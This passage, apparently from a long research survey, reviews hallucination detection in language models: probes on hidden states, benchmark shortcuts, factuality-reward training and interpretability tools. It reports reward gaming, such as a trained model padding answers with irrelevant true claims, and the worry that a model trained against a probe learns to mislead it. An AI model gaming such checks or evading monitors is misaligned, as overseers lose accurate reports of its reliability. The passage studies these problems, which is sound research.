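The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and its largest possible value is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model gives "Chicago" 90% and everything else 10%, and blocking the name changes the split to 50–50, the divergence is about 0.10.

An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The threshold is strict because some correct answers also fall below it, so an error can depend on the name as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated.

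The hidden states of the associated errors overlapped almost completely with those of correct answers. The silhouette coefficient is near 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are fully separate. At the last token, it was 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers, and 0.397 between unassociated errors and correct answers. The hidden states of the unassociated errors were also closer to one another, apparently because the shared wording of the query dominated them when the name contributed little information.

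Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this resemblance follows from the sorting, since they selected associated errors for their reliance on the name. As independent support, they report that corrupting the hidden states at the name, or at the last token, also strongly affected both correct answers and associated errors. I think this test is only partly independent, because corrupting the name disrupts much the same flow of information as blocking attention to it.

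The consequences for detection are clearer. Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each. They also tried two simple scores that need no hidden states. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors (AUROC) | Unassociated errors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
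| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A check for agreement among five sampled answers showed the same gap, scoring 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above guessing, so the hidden states hold some information that separates associated errors from correct answers. But detection would be unreliable in practice. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 7.5% for unassociated errors.

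The same difficulty appeared when the researchers trained the model to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new ones. It also refused 28% of the associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had previously got right, so it seems to have treated the two alike. After training on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, but the share depends on whom the questions are about. For the least popular people, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about 29% of errors were associated. People presumably ask chatbots more about famous people than obscure ones, so a test on randomly chosen names could make a probe look better than it would be in use.

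The evidence comes from two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and four kinds of personal fact. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the probe at the last token. Cheang and colleagues did not test long answers or models that reason before answering.

### Why an associated error may still be missing knowledge

The division between associated and unassociated errors may not match the division between misapplied and missing knowledge, because the two rest on different experiments. Blocking attention measures how much a wrong answer depended on the person's name, while re-elicitation tests whether rewording the question brings out the right answer.

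Suppose a model is asked who a famous physicist's mother was and names the physicist's wife. The answer depends heavily on the physicist's name, so the error is associated, but the model may never have learned who the mother was. If so, rewording the question would not help. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy could be a similar case, since the name was familiar but the model apparently lacked the fact.

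Conversely, a model might complete "The name of the father of …" with a common first name, making little use of the person's identity, and still recall the right man when asked "Who was his father?" The error would be unassociated even though the knowledge was accessible. Cheang and colleagues did not reword their queries, so nobody knows how far the two divisions overlap. A developer therefore cannot tell from a probe's score whether an error calls for more training data or for better recall of what the model has already learned.

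### Shortcuts in the test data

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to error. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets to find out how often this happens. They used 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but ran all the methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. They ran four methods on the other 11 models, using two of the datasets.

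Four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, supply ready-made right and wrong answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the prompt contains both. A detector might then learn to recognise the style of the false answers. As a control, they built a baseline that does not use the model. It measures the similarity between the words in the false answer and those in the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

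The figure of 0.98 is weaker evidence against probes than it looks, because the baseline sees the reference answer, which no detector has in use. If the baseline compares a correct answer with that same reference, the similarity is exactly 1, and a false answer in different words will nearly always score lower. The result shows that right and wrong answers differ in wording, but not that a probe could exploit the difference. A fairer control would be a classifier that reads only the answer under test. SAPLMA also scored just 0.54 on HaluEval, so the supposed shortcut did not help every probe.

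Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed DRIFT, a probe that uses changes between four upper layers of a model. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but 0.62 in a rerun where the model wrote its own answers to the questions. The rerun changed the errors and their labels as well as the format, but a drop that large is a good reason to distrust the higher score.

The same doubt applies to some favourable newer results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four benchmarks, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Methods that compare several samples did not exceed 0.541. Without a control for wording, it is hard to know what these probes detect. It is also unclear why a simple probe does so well on HaluEval here and so badly in PARALLAX, unless the prompt format or the training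 matters a great deal.

RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, contains a simpler shortcut. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) reports that the hallucination rate varied greatly by task. In the test answers from Llama 2 7B, it was 82% for structured data, 35% for questions and 34% for summaries.

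They therefore tried a rule that flags every answer based on structured data and no others. With 150 answers per task, the rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and passes 197 of the 224 answers without hallucinations (88%). For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of these two percentages, or 0.71. SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same answers, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.71. ReDeEP, a more elaborate method that tracks how a model uses its sources, scored 0.73 to 0.75. When Dubanowska and colleagues separated the tasks, one version of ReDeEP fell from 0.73 overall to 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. Most of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations had come from differences between the tasks. A simple probe could also identify the structured-data task perfectly from hidden states, probably because those prompts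 have a distinctive format.

### Opposite results on the same benchmark

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their positive conclusions on HaluBench, which they describe as containing freely generated answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, SAPLMA scored 0.911 on HaluBench and DRIFT scored 0.915, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. According to the paper, HaluBench's labels come from an automatic judge, so the probes may partly have learned to predict another language model's verdicts. The wording of the answers could also have helped the probes, since the text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's main results, although the paper's description of the experiment says the baseline performs at chance on such data.

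On RAGTruth, which has human labels, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to guessing. But in their own results, a method that measures how hidden states vary across ten samples scored 0.78, and another probe scored 0.39. The two probes that scored highest on HaluBench still did no better than chance on RAGTruth, and the paper concludes that RAGTruth remains unsolved for detectors of this kind.

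That conclusion looks too strong. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) obtained AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth with a linear probe. The amount of data is a likely reason for the difference. PARALLAX used 500 answers from RAGTruth and kept a fifth for testing. That left 400 for training each probe, and DRIFT's probe has 49,164 inputs. The test set had only 100 answers, about 30 of them in the smaller class, so a detector that guesses at random could easily get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62.

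Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe on 15,090 answers and tested it on 2,700, and still had to prevent it from memorising its training examples. For their largest model, a probe that used all 5,120 numbers in the hidden state scored 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on new answers. When they kept only the 512 directions along which the hidden states varied most, the score on new answers rose to 0.894. Penalising large weights more heavily worked about equally well. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer and reading them from a middle layer also helped.

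RAGTruth has a second problem as a test of a model's own errors. Its labelled answers come from six 2023 models, which do not include Llama 3.3 70B. In PARALLAX, Llama must have either read other models' answers or written new ones that the human labels do not cover.

Rathmayr and colleagues probe a different model from the one that wrote the answer. This model, which they call the observer, reads the source passages, the question and the finished answer, and generates nothing. Because the probe uses only the observer's hidden states, it can check answers from closed models, but it cannot detect uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. It uses the observer's representation of the answer alongside its source to check faithfulness, which is closer to text comparison than to lie detection.

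Even so, the hidden states were more informative than the observer's verdict. When the researchers asked the same observers whether any part of the answer lacked support, the AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73. This test used a single untuned prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap. A text-only classifier reached 0.864, and averaging its score with the best probe's raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the two methods evidently catch partly different errors.

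The shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found explains little of this. The best probe scored 0.894 overall and nearly as high on structured data (0.880), questions (0.858) and summaries (0.838). It scored lower on GPT-4's answers (0.811). Only 9% of those answers contained hallucinations, compared with 35% in the test data as a whole, and the lower rate is probably closer to what an operator of a current model would face.

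### Performance outside the training data

Developers rarely have labelled examples of every kind of question users ask. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Most transfers between tasks within RAGTruth were not much better. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer among ten datasets. Their probes had some success between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, but otherwise rarely beat a detector that used only the model's output scores.

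Small changes in wording can make a probe fail. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated test sentences. A probe that has learned truth should be as accurate on "Paris is not the capital of France" as on "Paris is the capital of France". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested SAPLMA and other probes on altered versions of their statements, attributes truthfulness representations to superficial resemblance.

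The newest results are more encouraging, though uneven. Without training on HaluEval, the probes from Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.837 to 0.943 on its questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't apply to the summary scores. The doubts about HaluEval's wording also apply to the question scores. An operator would be unwise to rely on any of these probes without labelled examples from the intended use.

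Dubanowska and colleagues suggest detecting specific, well-defined kinds of hallucination, such as claims about an entity the model has no information about, instead of searching for a detector of all hallucinations.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

The most practical probes have a narrow target. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears, whereas a claim-by-claim check has to wait for a complete sentence.

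They had models write detailed answers to prompts about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so an obscure but real citation could be labeled a hallucination.

A marked phrase is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. Training therefore began by using every token's score and gradually shifted to using the highest score in each phrase. This allows a false phrase to have just one high-scoring token, while every token in a true phrase should still score low.

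On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's layers raised this to 0.90. On medical prompts not used in training, the probes scored 0.87 without adapters and 0.91 with them. They also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, scoring 0.86 and 0.88 respectively, even though these solutions contain no invented entities.

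At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities, the version with adapters caught 72% of the invented ones. If an answer contained 1,000 entities and 100 were invented, this version would catch 72 and raise 90 false alarms, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. The labels limit the precision of these measurements. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities, and in a separate test, Claude missed about 19% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

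Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on text by other models, usually with a drop of only 0.02 to 0.04. As with the observer probes, the signal therefore cannot depend entirely on information available only to the model that wrote the text. One possible explanation is that the probes detect whether a claim is familiar to the model reading it, and an invented court case is unfamiliar to any model. Probes did worse on answers by larger models, perhaps because the reading model did not recognise some of the correct facts in those answers.

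Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop answers in progress. On SimpleQA, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the system stopped at any token with a high score and replied "I don't know" instead, a larger share of the remaining answers was correct. But meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider too many for practical use.

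They also warn that the method may miss errors in which every entity is real and only the relation between them is false. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is such an error, and Cheang and colleagues expect this kind to look like correct recall. A citation to a nonexistent court case is easier to detect.

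## The argument that factuality checks are superficial

A factuality check can correctly identify a model's mistake without revealing why the model made it. Liang argues that most hallucination detection methods find errors without distinguishing the mechanisms behind them. Such methods are usually called "superficial", a charge that can be tested only if the term is defined. A check is superficial if its verdict would be the same regardless of what caused the statement.

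Checks against sources fit this definition exactly. They give two identical statements the same verdict against the same documents, even if one was a guess and the other came from a hoax in the training data. Consistency checks fit less well because their verdict depends on the cause of the error. They tend to flag a guessed birthday but pass a popular misconception. This is a weakness for someone who wants to catch every false statement, who would prefer a check that is superficial in this sense.

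The argument against relying on checks has four premises:

1. The same false sentence can have different causes.
2. Common checks do not tell these causes apart.
3. The remedy that works depends on the cause.
4. Selecting or training models on a check can improve the score without removing the cause.

If all four hold, passing a check is weak evidence that a model will be reliable on new questions.

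### One sentence, several causes

Language models can produce the same false sentence for different reasons. One model could write "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with the city, even though it answers "Honolulu" when the question is worded differently. A very small model might never have learned his birthplace and might guess a large American city. A chatbot with a search tool could copy the sentence from an unreliable page.

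This framing assumes that each error has one cause, but errors often have several. When DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday for Adam Kalai, the rarity of the fact, tests that reward guessing, and an internal preference for answering may all have contributed. Changing any one of them might have prevented the error.

It is therefore better to define causes by what would have prevented the error. Two identical false sentences have different causes if different changes to the model, its training or its sources would have prevented them. The first premise is hard to deny under this definition. But "the cause" of a hallucination then depends partly on which changes a developer can make.

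### What a verdict reveals about the cause

Probes have the best chance of telling causes apart because they read the model's hidden states. Using two separate probes, Cheang and colleagues measured detection rates of 60% for associated errors and 87% for the rest. If a single probe had both rates, then with LLaMA's mix of errors, associated errors would make up about 12% of the errors it flagged and 37% of those it missed. An operator could therefore infer little about the cause from a flag. The misses would be more informative, but an operator doesn't know which unflagged answers are wrong.

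A probe may also detect something that only tends to accompany errors. Cheang and colleagues measured the length of the hidden-state vectors at the person's name. When an error did not draw on stored knowledge about the person, these vectors were about 5% shorter in the middle layers than for correct answers. When an error did draw on such knowledge, they were about as long as for correct answers. Earlier research had linked longer vectors to names that appear more often in training. A probe that relies on this difference detects obscure names, which is useful because models make more mistakes about obscure people, but it does not detect falsehood. Probes that read hidden states therefore do not necessarily get closer to the cause of an error than text checks do.

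Well-chosen questions can reveal more than a single verdict. TrapQA's separate questions about the decisive facts and the rewordings in the re-elicitation test both help distinguish missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge, even though they use only the model's answers. But both methods require knowing the right answer in advance, so they cannot check answers to questions where it is unknown.

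The usual reply to the second premise is that a check can stop a false claim without identifying its cause, and this is true. An editor can look up every reference in a manuscript and delete the ones that don't exist without knowing why a model invented them. The cause matters when someone wants to repair the model or predict its next mistakes.

### Whether the remedy depends on the cause

Most of the evidence for the third premise comes from attempts to change the model's own behaviour. Existing methods corrected a far larger share of misapplied-knowledge errors than of missing-knowledge errors, and refusal training worked much better on unassociated errors than on associated ones.

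Search and other tools are the best counterexample, since they may address several causes of hallucination at once. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated errors on TrapQA. The profiles supplied facts to models that lacked them and helped models that had the facts but failed to use them. A developer who could always supply the right document would not need to know which problem a model had.

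Those profiles were accurate and contained the decisive fact, but a search does not guarantee either. In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, methods that supplied external knowledge left most missing-knowledge errors uncorrected. Search can also introduce errors from unreliable pages. The third premise is therefore much stronger for changes to the model itself than for systems that give the model a reliable source.

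### Selecting and training on a factuality score

Even just using a factuality check to choose between models can favour the less accurate one. Suppose model A gets 30% of questions wrong. Its errors vary between samples on 20% of questions and repeat every time on 10%. Model B gets 35% wrong, with varying errors on 5% and repeated errors on 30%. A consistency check that catches only varying errors would flag 20% of A's answers and 5% of B's, so a developer who chose the model with fewer flags would choose B, which makes more mistakes.

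Training on a score creates stronger pressure. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a check gives each a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied this to Llama 3.1 8B. Their check, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and searches Google for evidence on each. The full reward for an answer with T claims, F of them supported, is

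reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. The researchers trained versions of the model with different values of the weights λ and μ, and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

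| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
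| All three, ten times that weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer about Leon Wildes described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Padding answers with true claims had raised factuality scores before, and here training produced the padding although nobody had asked for it.

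The relevance term can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a direct answer has 18 supported claims out of 20, and a rambling one has 20 out of 20. On precision alone, they score 18/21 = 0.86 and 20/21 = 0.95. If the judge prefers the direct answer to the original model's answer, but doesn't prefer the rambling one to it, a bonus of 0.1 raises the direct answer's score to 0.96, just above the rambling one's.

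Some of the improvement in the model trained on precision and relevance was real, rather than a result of gaming the check. The model made half as many unsupported claims as the original and more supported ones, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore in training and the standard version in the final test, so the model is less likely to have merely adapted to one program. But both versions work in much the same way, and the study had no human fact-checkers. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned the quirks of this kind of check.

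### A reward that accepts "I don't know"

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. An answer scores 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a correct answer. For Qwen3-8B, this training cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of short questions answered wrongly from 60.6% to 27.6%.

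What changed was mainly when the model answered. From the published figures for PopQA, a set of short factual questions, one can work out the full breakdown:

| Qwen3-8B on PopQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 20% | 71% | about 8% |
| After training | 18% | 27% | 55% |

When told to make its best guess on every question, the model was right 20.2% of the time before training and 20.6% after, so it had learned almost no new facts. Even after training, when it could decline to answer, 60% of the answers it gave were wrong.

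This result partly supports the fourth premise, since the score improved a great deal even though the training did not supply the missing facts. However, Kalai and colleagues count the reward for guessing as a separate cause of hallucination, and this training replaced it with a reward that does not favour guessing. On their account, the training removed one cause and left another. An open rubric would also address the reward for guessing.

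The all-or-nothing reward favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims earns the reward 59% of the time, but one with 20 claims earns it only 12% of the time. When the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak, the model produced very brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. In the main experiment, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false ones.

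Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on VeriScore alone. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while under the all-or-nothing reward it fell to 53.9. Their rule was to stop training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so it is uncertain how well the all-or-nothing reward would hold up under longer training.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that also takes account of what the model already knows and needs no search during training. It uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a separate model that scores truthfulness, both based on knowledge that the original model can already express correctly. This addresses the cause of hallucination more directly than a plain factuality score, which rewards any true sentence, because it encourages the model to use what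 it has learned.

### Probes as rewards

If the trouble with text checks is that they see only the text, an obvious alternative is to reward what a probe finds in the hidden states. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this with Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds checkable claims as the model writes, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct it.
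3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward.
4. In use, the system can insert the retraction or correction into the answer before the model continues.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the trained model made 10 fewer to begin with, retracted or corrected 13, and avoided another 35 because it wrote more accurately once its answer contained earlier corrections. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. Much of the 58% reduction therefore comes from monitoring the model as it writes, and an operator would lose that part by switching the probes off.

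The ten-point improvement in the model itself is still notable because Prasad and colleagues did not reward it directly. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the improvement did not come from saying less.

A common worry is that a model trained against a probe will learn to produce hidden states that mislead the probe. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could influence the reward only through what it wrote. After training, the probes selected equally good corrections whether they were run on the frozen copy or on the new model, so there was no sign of evasion. Prasad and colleagues accept that this could change with more training.

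The method still depended on text checks, though, because Prasad and colleagues trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to judge the claims. The reward probes are in effect a cheap imitation of Gemini, costing about $3,800 to run over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini itself. The final evaluation used much the same Gemini set-up, so an error that Gemini consistently misses could persist through training and go undetected in the evaluation.

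The monitoring probes also missed 44% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers. Prasad and colleagues did not sort the missed hallucinations by cause. If the probes have the same blind spot that Cheang and colleagues found, associated errors would be overrepresented among those missed, and training would be least effective at reducing the errors that most resemble correct recall.

### A true answer reached by a bad route

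Suppose a model links each famous person to one city and outputs that city for any question about where the person did something. Asked where Obama worked as a community organiser, it correctly outputs Chicago. It also outputs Chicago when asked where he was born, which is wrong. A factuality check rightly marks the first answer true, but it doesn't show that the model would have given the same answer to any such question about Obama.

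This model scores 90% on a test in which the associated city happens to be right 90% of the time. Someone who saw only that score couldn't tell that the model would give the wrong birthplace for nearly everyone who became famous somewhere else.

The first score is still useful, however. If the model answers 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true accuracy on questions of that kind is probably between 88% and 92%. This is true however the model produces its answers, because the calculation assumes only that the questions were chosen randomly. The argument's conclusion is therefore too broad as it stands. Passing a check is good evidence of accuracy on new questions like those in the test, but weak evidence of accuracy on questions that differ in ways that affect the model's answers.

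Better test questions can expose some faulty routes to a correct answer. For example, asking where Obama was born, studied and worked would reveal that a model names the same city each time. Another approach is to grade the model's written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward based on both the correctness of the final answer and the support for each sentence of the reasoning. A language model judges whether evidence supports each sentence. A model that reasoned "Obama spent his whole life in Chicago, so he worked there" would lose points for the false first step.

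However, written reasoning may leave out the steps that matter, and this problem seems to be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Grading such a model's written steps would cover less of the process that produced the answer.

### How far anyone can explain the causes

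Calling a check superficial implies that something deeper is available, but explanations of how models work internally are also incomplete. Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the update for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

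Cammarata is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier evidence of hopelessly tangled networks was misread. Even if he is right, explaining a particular hallucination would still require showing which neurons changed the answer.

According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier than explaining it completely. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

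Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of these tools. It consists of two language models. The first turns a hidden state into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

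1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the hidden states)

A value of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carry much, but not all, of the information in the hidden states.

This training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, and some contain false claims. For example, the tool might describe a text about a historical dynasty as mentioning a particular king when it does not. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The tool for explaining a model's errors therefore hallucinates too, and its users rely on a kind of consistency check.

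An imperfect explanation of a model's behavior can still help researchers find the cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in another language. A check on the output could have flagged every Russian answer without identifying those examples.
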